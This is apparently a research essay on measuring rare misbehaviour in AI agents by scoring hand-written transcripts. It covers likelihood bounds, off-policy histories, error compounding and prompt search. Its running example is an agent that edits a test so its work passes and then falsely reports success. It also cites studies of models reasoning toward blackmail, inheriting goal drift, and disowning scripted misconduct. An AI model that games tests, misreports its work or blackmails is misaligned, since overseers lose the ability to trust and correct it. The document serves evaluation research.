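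The best proposal is the tested model's own distribution of misbehaviour, which the evaluator doesn't have. Researchers have tried to approximate similar distributions for other purposes. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a proposal to draw outputs that a reward function scores badly, and keeps it working as the main model changes during training. The aim is to make those outputs rarer. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* mixes the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy altered so that it no longer tends to refuse. Samples from the mixture help estimate how often the original complies with harmful requests.

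### Transluce's propensity bound

In 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used a bound of this type, which it called the *propensity bound*, or PRBO. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page about partner organisations, describes the PRBO as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy criteria written in ordinary language.

"How much" calls for a judge that gives a score instead of a yes or no. The derivation extends easily to this. If s(τ) is a score between 0 and 1, and q only produces trajectories with a score above zero, then

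$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[\log s(\tau) + \log P(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P}\big[s(\tau)\big]$$

The right side is the log of the model's average score. When every score is 0 or 1, this is again the log of the behaviour rate.

Transluce needed the bound to search for realistic prompts that bring out a given behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning to train language models, called investigator agents, to write these prompts. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann explains that the reward is sparse when the behaviour is very rare. Nearly every prompt produces harmless replies and gets no reward, so the investigator has little to learn from. Sampling from a separate proposal model gives a smoother reward, because a prompt can raise the bound well before the target model misbehaves in an ordinary sample.

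Li and colleagues, including Schwettmann, had earlier searched for prompts that make one chosen response probable, which corresponds to a proposal containing only that response. With the PRBO, a prompt can earn reward by making many different responses that fit the criteria more probable. Transluce applied the method to open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to 3Blue1Brown, the investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

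The published work is single-turn, with one prompt and one reply. The inequality also holds for agents, but the gap between the bound and the true rate tends to widen as the transcript gets longer. If the proposal's mismatch with the agent's own misbehaviour averages 0.05 nats per token, the bound falls short by 2 nats over a 40-token reply. That is a factor of about 7, so a true rate of 3% would give a bound of 0.4%. Over the 400 tokens of the bug-fix script, the bound falls short by 20 nats, and the same 3% rate would give a bound of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

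That is far better than 10⁻⁸⁷, and it may be good enough to guide a search for prompts. But as a measurement it has the same weakness as the single script, since a proposal that happens to fit model A better than model B can still make A look worse. An evaluator can instead use importance sampling, which averages the ratio P(τ)/q(τ) itself. This estimates the behaviour rate directly if the proposal covers every way the agent misbehaves.

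## Why environment feedback makes a script off-policy

A proposal model that acts in a live environment gets real replies to whatever it does. A model scored on a script instead reads prearranged replies to things it might never have done. The argument that this makes a script off-policy runs as follows:

1. The model gives each scripted action a probability based on the scripted history before it.
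2. That history contains actions the model might not have taken and replies the author may have invented.
3. If the model had acted differently early on, the environment would have replied differently, and the model would have faced different choices later.
4. The scores of the later actions therefore describe situations that the model may never reach in its own runs.

Teacher forcing means scoring a model on a fixed history, and almost any hand-written script contains actions the model wouldn't have taken. The claim that one different early action changes everything after it needs explaining.

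### A run that leaves the script

For simplicity, we assume that the bug-fix agent that cheats in 3 of every 100 runs only ever does so by editing the test. Its runs divide as in this made-up table, where each figure covers every possible wording of an action.

| What the agent does first | What it learns | Share of runs | Chance that it then edits the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the test file, as in the script | What the test expects | 20% | 10% |
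| Edits the source file, and the repair works | All tests pass | 60% | 0% |
| Edits the source file, and the repair fails | A new error message | 20% | 5% |

Runs that open the test file first contribute 2 percentage points of cheating, and failed repairs contribute 1.

In 80% of runs, the agent edits the source file first, so it never faces the choice in the script, where the test file is open and the source is unchanged. Usually the repair works and the agent has no reason to cheat. When the repair fails, the agent decides how to respond to an error message that isn't in the script.

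If further training makes the agent cheat after half of its failed repairs instead of 5% of them, the overall rate rises from 3% to 12%. The script's likelihood doesn't change, because none of its factors involves a failed repair. A change in the environment can also raise the rate without affecting the script's likelihood. If the bug is harder and only a quarter of repairs work, the rate rises from 3% to 5% with the same model.

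In general, the behaviour rate is a sum over the points at which the agent could first cheat:

$$R \;=\; \sum_{h} d(h)\, c(h)$$

Here h ranges over histories in which the agent hasn't yet cheated, d(h) is the probability that a real run reaches h, and c(h) is the probability that the next action is a cheat. c(h) depends on the model, while d(h) depends on both the model's earlier actions and the environment's replies to them. Scoring a script measures c at one history but does not measure d.

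Fujikawa and colleagues had the same problem when comparing agents on shared trajectories. They wanted to estimate a difference averaged over the histories an agent visits when it runs, but their trajectories came from a different source. Their error bound therefore includes a term for the distance λ between the two trajectory distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. For hand-written sabotage that an agent rarely produces, λ would be close to 1. The bound would then allow an error as large as the largest possible difference, so it would not guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

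Tests of ordinary chatbots suggest that fixed histories miss real failures. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* examined fixed tests, published in February 2024, of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it. Models released within a year of the tests almost never failed them. A search that adapted its messages to each model's replies still found failures, with average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on three tasks. The search made a few thousand queries to each model, so some of its advantage comes from the number of queries rather than from better histories.

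### Where a script departs from a real run

A script can depart from the agent's own runs in its past actions, its observations and its reasoning.

When the model scores the final report in the bug-fix script, the history already contains a test edit that the model might not have made. Teacher forcing does something similar within a single answer, scoring each token after earlier tokens that the model might not have picked. But an agent's environment responds to its actions, so a different early action can bring in new information from outside the model, which can't happen between the tokens of a single answer.

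Scripted observations create a mismatch when the real environment would not have returned them after the scripted actions. It doesn't matter that someone else wrote them, because an agent doesn't write its own observations in a real run either. Suppose the script's author assumes that the edit makes everything pass, but the real file contains a second test that still fails. The script then measures how readily the model reports success after a clean result, while a real run would measure what it reports when one test is still failing, which is a harder test of its honesty. A single-turn answer can't have this mismatch, because the environment doesn't reply partway through.

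A script may omit the agent's private reasoning or include invented reasoning. The shared histories that Fujikawa and colleagues use leave out the original agent's system prompt, reasoning, plans and summaries. A model that sees the agent edit a test in such a history has no record of why. Some agents discard their reasoning after each turn, so a history without it is normal for them. But a script that goes straight to the next action still skips the reasoning that would have come before it. The same mismatch arises in single-turn answers whenever the model normally reasons before it answers.

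If an author fills the gap by writing the reasoning, the model may not respond to it as it would to its own. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that reason their way towards blackmail in a simulated scenario. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or mentions of consequences. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in other contexts had little effect on the blackmail rate. They then had the model generate many candidate sentences at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, cutting the rate by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence.

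The model's own sentences from other contexts did no better than handwritten ones, so fit with the preceding text seems to matter more than authorship. The immediate effects were less dramatic, though. In the blackmail scenario, the reasoning changed course after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of the model's own, and showed no effect after 24.5% and 11.4% respectively. The model's own sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, which would explain part of the difference. Still, if an author writes "this test is probably wrong, so I'll change it" into a script, the next action may not have the probability it would have had if the model had produced that thought itself.

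### Unfamiliar text makes predictions less certain

Text from another source also affects how sharply a model predicts what comes next. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with *entropy*, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens:

$$H \;=\; -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

They collected answers to the same 20 prompts from five chat models and ran each model on all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was near zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token for those with about 70 billion. They found no gap in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

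When a model samples its own text, the average log-probability per token is minus the entropy. If a scripted history raised the entropy by 0.3 nats per token, a 100-token action written by the model from that point would score about 30 nats lower on average. The effect on a scripted action is less certain. Spreading the probability out moves it from likely tokens to very unlikely ones. Most tokens in a sabotage command are routine syntax and file names, so the command's total log-probability would probably fall, even if the one token that makes it sabotage became more likely.

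A single odd token can start this off. In another experiment, G. and Lindsey held a context fixed and appended one token, which they chose from different ranks of the model's own predictions. They then measured the entropy of the next prediction, H′. With S for the *surprise* of the added token, which is minus its log-probability, the results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \;\approx\; a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

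The slope a was positive, so the model was less certain of what came next after a more surprising token. Directly changing its internal representation of surprise also made the model's entropy rise and fall accordingly, which is evidence that the relationship is causal.

The same words can have this effect in one history and not in another. The rest of an answer that had to start with "Haggis is" had higher entropy when the prompt was to think of a food than when it was to describe haggis. G. and Lindsey found the same pattern in the chat model for all eight topics they tried. They didn't test agents, whose histories mix the model's own text with long stretches of tool output, and they say they don't know how the effect behaves there.

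### Past misbehaviour makes more of it likely

If the agent in a transcript has already misbehaved, more misbehaviour can be the most natural continuation, and the scripted history then raises the score.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the mechanism with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns to predict the behaviour of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Then the model has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 with probability one half. In everything it learned from, the opened box held the prize, so it now predicts a prize with certainty. It has treated its own guess as if it were the expert's knowledge. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written "do", which gives no information about where the prize already was:

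$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In a sabotage script, the hidden fact is what sort of agent is acting. Suppose a model predicts as if the agent were honest with probability 99% and dishonest with probability 1%. Suppose also that dishonest agents edit the test half the time and honest ones do so once in a thousand. After a scripted test edit, the probability that the agent is dishonest rises from 1% to about 83%. If dishonest agents give a false final report 90% of the time and honest ones 5%, the edit raises the probability of a false report from 6% to 76%.

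The 76% would be correct for a run in which the model had edited the test itself, since it would see the same text. But it would be a badly wrong estimate of how often the model lies in runs where it leaves the test alone. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem disappears when the hidden fact is visible, because the model then has nothing more to learn about it from past actions. Their argument concerns models that learn by prediction, and further training could weaken the effect.

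Experiments have found the effect in some models and not in others. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. With an error-free history, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at that turn, but even they got worse as the errors increased.

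Qwen3 models that reason before answering were an exception and stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation. Alternatively, they suggest, earlier turns may have had less influence because the reasoning from those turns had been removed from the history. A model could also imitate arithmetic mistakes without imitating sabotage.

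*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel. Its agents manage a stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages in the simulation press them to cut emissions instead. *Drift* is roughly the share of the budget in stocks that don't serve the assigned goal. All the newer models tested had almost no drift over 30 steps of their own. The same models then took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, after 30 steps in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, generally further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal.

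Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 behave alike in their own runs of this simulation. However, if both are given a transcript that opens with 30 steps of another agent's drift, Qwen3-235B will look far more prone to drift. The models do respond differently to a bad history, but neither produces that history by itself, so scoring them on the script can misrepresent how they behave in their own runs.

The portfolio also complicates the comparison, because past actions in a script change the state of the environment as well as the text, and the model's later choices include how it handles that state. In a related experiment where the goal changed partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, but it differs from choosing to buy the wrong stocks.

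Imitation probably explains part of the inherited drift. *Technical Report (2025)*, an earlier study of goal drift, replaced the agent's past messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these examples. But the study counted failing to call the right tools as maximum drift, so the experiment is better evidence that models copy a pattern from their history than that they take on a new goal.

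### When a model recognises inserted text

A model may also treat scripted actions as someone else's. Text that an evaluator places in the model's turn is called a *prefill*, and a script fills all of the agent's turns with prefills. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models notice prefills. They began with trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that the model answered consistently across seven phrasings. They then inserted text that made the model seem to favour the other option.

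When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the text, it denied writing 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never denied writing untouched text. It also often returned to its usual answer without identifying the insertion, and did so in 28% of cases when the insertion was a complete fabricated turn, the method most like a script.

Nobody asks the model who wrote the history during a scoring pass, so this unannounced return to its usual behaviour matters more than explicit detection. In Wang and colleagues' data, detecting an insertion and returning to usual behaviour were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). An unfamiliar writing style mainly made models more likely to identify an insertion, while content that conflicted with their preferences mainly made them abandon it. When models only had to continue an altered conversation, they almost never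 remarked on the alteration.

Work on the models' internals also separates the two. G. and Lindsey found that when Llama 3.1 70B reports whether its answer began with a prefill, it compares the answer with an intention stored while it read the question. When they replaced the stored information with information from a different question, they could make the model report a prefill where there was none, in all eight subjects. The model makes this comparison only when it is about to report, and the comparison does not use the representation of surprise that affects entropy.

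*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* describes a similar check in Claude models. Researchers put an out-of-place word in a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The models usually called the word an accident. They were more likely to accept it as intended if the researchers had artificially activated the matching concept inside the model before the word appeared, but not if they activated it afterwards.

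Models often seem to recognise that a transcript of misconduct is not their own. Wang and colleagues had models continue trajectories that began with seriously misaligned actions, then asked who had written the earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned them in 88% of cases. The test had no control group, because it is hard to get transcripts in which the model itself behaves that badly. A model that disowns all misconduct, including its own, would therefore give the same result. On ordinary coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

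Some of the clues were accidents of the test set-up. Evaluation software added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing the tags changed the results substantially.

A low score on a sabotage script could therefore mean that the model wouldn't sabotage the task, or that the transcript didn't read like the model's own work. Wang and colleagues warn that developers could overestimate a model's alignment for this reason. Evaluators can't correct for these biases with a standard adjustment, because a history of bad behaviour makes some models more likely to continue it and others less likely. The effect depends on the model, on whether it reasons first, and on how much the script conflicts with what the model would normally do.

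### Does the chain rule remove the problem?

One could object that, by the chain rule, none of this makes the score wrong. If the model would hardly ever make the first scripted move, the script likelihood already includes that move's low probability as a factor, so the later factors need no correction for describing an unlikely situation.

A model's next-token probabilities depend only on the preceding text, so the same history gives the same predictions whoever wrote it. A script's total likelihood is therefore also the same whoever wrote it. Text is off-policy only in relation to a question about what happens in the model's own runs.

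But the total is the probability of one path, and the failed repairs in the example are on a different one. Only the full product discounts a late action for how unlikely the model was to reach it. The objection relies on this discount, and most of the shorter versions of the score lose it. The mean per token gives the final report the same weight as the opening move, even if the model would reach that report only once in a million runs. The probability of a single decisive token leaves out the earlier factors.

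The objection holds completely if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always produce the same replies, and the script's author recorded those replies by carrying out the scripted actions. For the bug-fix task, each run must start from an identical copy of the file system, and the test output must omit timings and anything else that varies between runs. Every environment factor is then 1. If the script also includes whatever reasoning the agent writes, and the evaluator uses the agent's own software and sampling settings, the script likelihood is exactly the probability that a real run produces this transcript.

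Even then, the script covers only one way of cheating. For the agent in the example, the script's probability is the same whether the agent cheats in 3% of its runs or in 12%.

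## How errors accumulate over a long transcript

The bug-fix script has four actions, but an agent working on a real project may take hundreds. People often warn that errors compound over such lengths, but they can mean three different things by this. First, small differences in wording add up in the score. Second, an agent that strays a little from a demonstrated path may then stray further. Third, some argue that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length.

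### Small differences in wording add up

Suppose one token determines whether the agent edits the test, and the model writes that token with probability 0.03. The token contributes −3.5 nats to the script's total log-likelihood of −200. The other 399 tokens contribute −196.5 nats, and most of them are command syntax, file names and the sentences around them.

Suppose further training raises the probability of the decision from 0.03 to 0.30. This would alarm a safety evaluator, but it only raises the score from −200 to −197.7, a gain of 2.3 nats. Another model might be no more inclined to edit the test but have about 1.2% lower log loss on the remaining tokens. Its score would also be about 2.3 nats higher (1.2% of 196.5), and each of those tokens would need to be only 0.6% more probable on average. The evaluator can't tell from the total score which change happened.

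The problem gets worse as the script gets longer, and how quickly depends on whether the per-token differences between the models are consistent or random. If one model predicts the author's style slightly better, most of the differences have the same sign and their sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If the differences are random and independent, their sum typically grows with the square root of that number. With a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, the random part is about 10 nats over 400 tokens and 32 nats over 4,000. The tenfold change in the probability of the decision adds 2.3 nats at either length. Averaging over many scripts reduces the random part but leaves any consistent difference in style. The same accumulation makes importance weights vary widely on long trajectories.

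Measurements on ordinary text suggest that dilution is common. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding by Fang and colleagues that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, correlated at −0.96 with performance on other tasks when measured on those tokens, but had almost no correlation when measured on the other 91%. The tasks tested ability and not misbehaviour, but the result shows how averaging over all tokens can obscure differences on the informative ones.

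### What averaging per token keeps and loses

Length normalisation divides the total by the number of tokens, which makes scripts of different lengths comparable. The dilution remains, because the division shrinks every token's contribution equally. In the bug-fix script, the mean rises from −0.5 to about −0.494 whether the model has become more inclined to edit the test or better at predicting file names. In a 4,000-token script with one decisive token, a tenfold rise in that token's probability moves the mean by 0.0006 nats. A consistent style difference of 0.005 nats per token moves the mean by 0.005 nats at any length, so its effect grows relative to that of the decision as scripts get longer.

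Averaging also loses the lower bound that the total can provide on the behaviour rate. The mean of −0.5 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.61. If an agent cheats in 3% of its runs, 0.61 is about twenty times the actual rate, so it is not a lower bound.

An author can also raise the mean by padding the script, even though the longer script is less probable. For example, adding 400 tokens of predictable boilerplate at −0.05 nats each lowers the total from −200 to −220 but raises the mean from −0.5 to −0.275.

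Fujikawa and colleagues had 100 open-weight models score 500 recorded trajectories from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, then tried to predict each model's success rate on different tasks in the same simulation. Predictions from a model's mean log-likelihood correlated with its actual success rate at only 0.20, compared with 0.63 for predictions from its parameter count. When they subtracted each model's mean and used the pattern that remained, the correlation rose to 0.88. They conclude that the useful information is in which actions a model gives relatively high likelihood in which situations, not in the overall level. This is a good reason not to rank models by their mean score, although the study measured success at household tasks rather than misbehaviour.

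### How one wrong step can cost a whole run

In a rollout, an agent that makes a wrong move has to continue from wherever that move led. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains systems to copy a demonstrator, have studied this problem in detail. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the situations a demonstrator met and trains a learner to choose the same action in each. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound because the learner's actions change the situations it meets later. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

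$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

Here J is the expected total cost of a run with T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The demonstrator is π\* and the learner is π. The error rate ε is the chance that the learner would choose a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the steps of the demonstrator's own runs.

With an error rate of 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 25. If each error added a cost of 1 and had no later consequences, the expected extra cost would be 0.5.

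The factor of 50 between these figures assumes the worst possible timing, with the first error at the start of the run. Suppose a learner steering a car takes a wrong turn at the first junction in half its runs, but would otherwise copy the demonstrator perfectly on the demonstrator's road. Its error rate on that road, averaged over 50 steps, is 0.01. If the wrong turn leads to unfamiliar roads where every step is an error, half the runs contain 50 errors each, and the average is 25 per run.

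Other patterns of error, with the same average rate, cost less:

| Pattern of errors | Expected cost over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Each error costs one step | 0.5 |
| Each error reverses all later predictions until the next error | 9.4 |
| Errors are equally likely at every step, and the learner never recovers | 10.9 |
| All errors come at the first step, and the learner never recovers | 25 |

The value of 9.4 comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work on predicting sequences. The formula fits a task with two possible answers, where one error makes every later answer wrong until another error happens to correct it.

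Recovery can remove the quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound on the extra cost, uTε. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the learner reaches by itself, and u is the most that one wrong action could add to the cost if the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator could always limit the damage to three steps, the bound for the same error rate and length would be 1.5.

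They built a training method called DAgger on this idea. The learner acts, the demonstrator gives the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the examples collected so far, so it practises on the situations its own mistakes produce. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

### When the extra factor disappears

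Language models train with the log loss, which rewards a model for giving high probability to each token in the training text. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning with this loss can avoid the extra factor of T. Their most favourable result requires that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and that the demonstrator always chooses the same action in the same situation.

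Under these conditions and with a fixed number of demonstrations, the bound on the extra cost grows in proportion to T when each step can cost up to 1. If the total cost of a run has a fixed limit, the bound doesn't grow with T.

The log loss achieves this because the log-probabilities of the actions in a demonstration add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Training therefore brings the learner's distribution over complete trajectories, including any drift, close to the demonstrator's. Suppose training has reduced the chance of departing at least once from a 50-step demonstration to 1%. A departure adds a penalty of at most 50, so the expected extra penalty is at most 0.5.

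The older bound gives the same answer, because a 1% chance of departure over 50 steps means an average error rate of at most 0.0002, and 50² × 0.0002 is 0.5. Ross and colleagues took the error rate as given, while Foster and colleagues asked how small training can make it. When every step uses the same parameters, a longer demonstration provides more evidence about the same policy, which offsets the added chances to go wrong.

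If the learner has separate parameters for each step, longer demonstrations stop helping in this way, and the error can again grow with the square of the sequence length. The guarantee is also weaker when the demonstrator acts partly at random. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, study the case where no available model matches the source exactly, which Foster and colleagues mostly set aside. They derive matching upper and lower bounds on how sequence length affects the error.

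### Applying these bounds to a script

When an evaluator scores a script, nobody trains the model on it, so Foster and colleagues' guarantee about the result of training doesn't apply. The bound from Ross and colleagues requires only an error rate, whatever its source, so its reasoning still works for comparing two agents in the same environment.

Suppose agents A and B would choose differently at an average of 1% of the steps in A's runs. Over 50 steps, the chance that they choose differently at least once can be as high as 50%. If A cheats in 3% of its runs, B could cheat in up to 53% of its own, so close agreement at each step is only weak evidence that the two will behave alike over a long task.

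Even this loose limit requires the evaluator to measure disagreement on histories from A's own runs, and a hand-written script doesn't provide those histories. The error bound that Fujikawa and colleagues derive for shared reference trajectories also grows with length.

Scoring also doesn't measure whether an agent recovers after misbehaving. Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of starting to misbehave at any step, but one returns to honest work at the next step and the other never does. Both give a 50-step transcript of honest work the same likelihood, because it contains no misbehaviour to recover from. In their own 50-step runs, the agent that recovers misbehaves for about 0.5 steps on average, and the other for 10.9.

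### The argument that success decays exponentially

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known version of the claim that errors compound while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He aimed it at *autoregressive* language models, which generate text one token at a time from what came before. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of notes in Japanese, reproduces his wording. He imagines a tree of correct answers and lets e be the probability that a generated token leaves it. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

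$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of no errors is 37% over 100 tokens and 1.8% over 400. LeCun concluded that training can reduce the error rate but can't eliminate the problem. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still making this argument in September 2025.

The likelihood of a script's exact wording decays exponentially with length. At an average of −0.5 nats per token, every additional 100 tokens divide it by about 5 × 10²¹. Correct answers and acts of sabotage can take many forms, so they needn't become rarer in this way. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly argues that ratios between joint probabilities shrink largely because so many variables are involved, which doesn't imply that the text stops being coherent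 or true.

LeCun's formula assumes that every token carries the same risk, whatever came before it. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The chain rule gives a version that doesn't need it:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t)$$

Here eₜ is the chance of leaving the tree at token t if the answer has stayed in it so far. This version is exact if leaving the tree means no continuation can make the answer correct. Whether the chance of success tends to zero as the answer gets longer depends on how eₜ changes. If eₜ stays at 1%, it does. If eₜ starts at 1% and falls as 1/t², the chance of success never drops below 98%.

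### Recovery from mistakes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and permanent, particularly when a program checks the model's work. A model that writes a faulty proof can read the checker's error message and correct the proof, so the error doesn't have to make the final answer wrong.

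*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this distinction with a measure of drift that becomes positive only when the model has committed to a meaning from which it can't get back to the target. Committing to the wrong conclusion therefore adds to the measured drift, while an odd word choice may not.

Even a modest chance of recovery greatly changes the forecast for a long run. Suppose an agent goes off track with probability 1% at each step and, once off track, returns with probability 20%. Its chance of being on track levels off at about 95%, since 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01) is about 0.95. If errors were permanent, fewer than 1% of runs would still be on track after 500 steps.

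Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, compared failed runs by an older GPT-4 model and a newer model. The newer model was markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The comparison covered only about 30 runs per model.

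Models don't always recover from an error, though. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when it comes from someone else but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could often find the error but didn't start checking for it.

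The independence assumption can also be too optimistic. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% per turn, a model would still have an even chance of having made no errors after 68 turns. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy fell during the run, partly because earlier errors led to more errors.

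Models that reason before answering did much better. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If every step had the same risk and the model could not recover from any error, that would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. The task is synthetic and GPT-5 dates from 2025, but such results show that e can be low enough for the exponential formula to predict little trouble on everyday tasks.

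### The few tokens that matter

Arbuzov and colleagues object that the formula treats every token as equally risky. They separate k *key tokens*, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \;\approx\; (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{\,n-k}$$

Suppose 36 of 400 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have an error rate of 0.01%. The chance of a correct answer is then about 67%, compared with 1.8% if every token had a 1% error rate.

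They go further and propose that k grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing once the model has settled the main facts. Success would then fall much more slowly than exponentially, or level off. They present this as a hypothesis based on other people's work, and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. The hypothesis seems more plausible for an essay that elaborates on a few claims than for an agent. An agent that makes a new decision every ten steps makes ten times as many decisions in a run ten times as long, so its success could still decay exponentially, though at a lower rate.

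### What success curves can show

Researchers have also tested whether agents' success rates decay exponentially as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted three types of curve to the results of 36 combinations of model and task. Exponential decay fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success followed a cliff or threshold pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model.

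METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time if it hasn't already failed. Its success rate would then halve with every fixed increase in task length. This model predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR found that it was between a sixth and a quarter, so success falls off faster on short tasks, relative to long ones, than a constant hazard rate would imply.

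Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the hazard rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that success curves can't support this conclusion, because tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. If half the tasks at every length carry a 10% risk of failure per step and the other half carry a 0.1% risk, the agent succeeds at 67% of 10-step tasks, 48% of 50-step tasks and 45% of 100-step tasks. The curve flattens as if the agent hardly ever failed after step 50, although the risk per step stays constant within each task.

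One way to avoid this problem is to run each task more than once. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, succeeding at it twice is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long with the same rate of risk. If the risk rises during the task, the single task with the same chance of success is less than twice as long.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For five frontier models in one release of the data, the matching task was less than double the length, which is evidence against a constant or falling risk. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, which this kind of data can't confirm. Zhao leaves open whether the risk rises during a task or only appears to because human time is a poor measure of difficulty. One therefore can't infer independent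 errors from a curve that looks exponential, or recovery by agents from a flatter one.

### More steps, more chances to misbehave

When an evaluator counts incidents of misbehaviour instead of correct answers, the same algebra can make an incident more likely as the run gets longer. If an honest agent has a constant 0.1% chance of starting to misbehave at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 4.9% over 50 steps and 39% over 500. The likelihood of a script that covers the whole run falls as the run gets longer, because each added action multiplies it by another factor below one. An evaluator who compared the total likelihoods of a 50-step and a 500-step script could conclude that the longer task was safer, although it is about eight times as likely to contain an incident.

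Sabotage that takes many consecutive steps requires the agent to keep going. If the agent has a 10% chance of abandoning the plan at each step, it completes a 20-step plan in about 12% of attempts. If earlier misbehaviour makes further misbehaviour more likely, the chance of abandoning the plan falls as the plan proceeds, and the agent completes it more often. A longer task gives the agent more opportunities to start such a plan, but the agent is less likely to finish a longer plan, so the effect of length on the behaviour rate depends on the kind of sabotage.

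## Searching for prompts that make a script likely

When the script likelihood serves as a search target, the model and the script τ stay fixed and the search varies the prompt x, meaning everything the agent reads before its first action:

$$x^{*} \;=\; \arg\max_{x}\; \log L(\tau \mid x)$$

In the bug-fix example, the search starts from a score of −200 nats and looks for instructions or a user request that raise it.

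### Why a search would use this score

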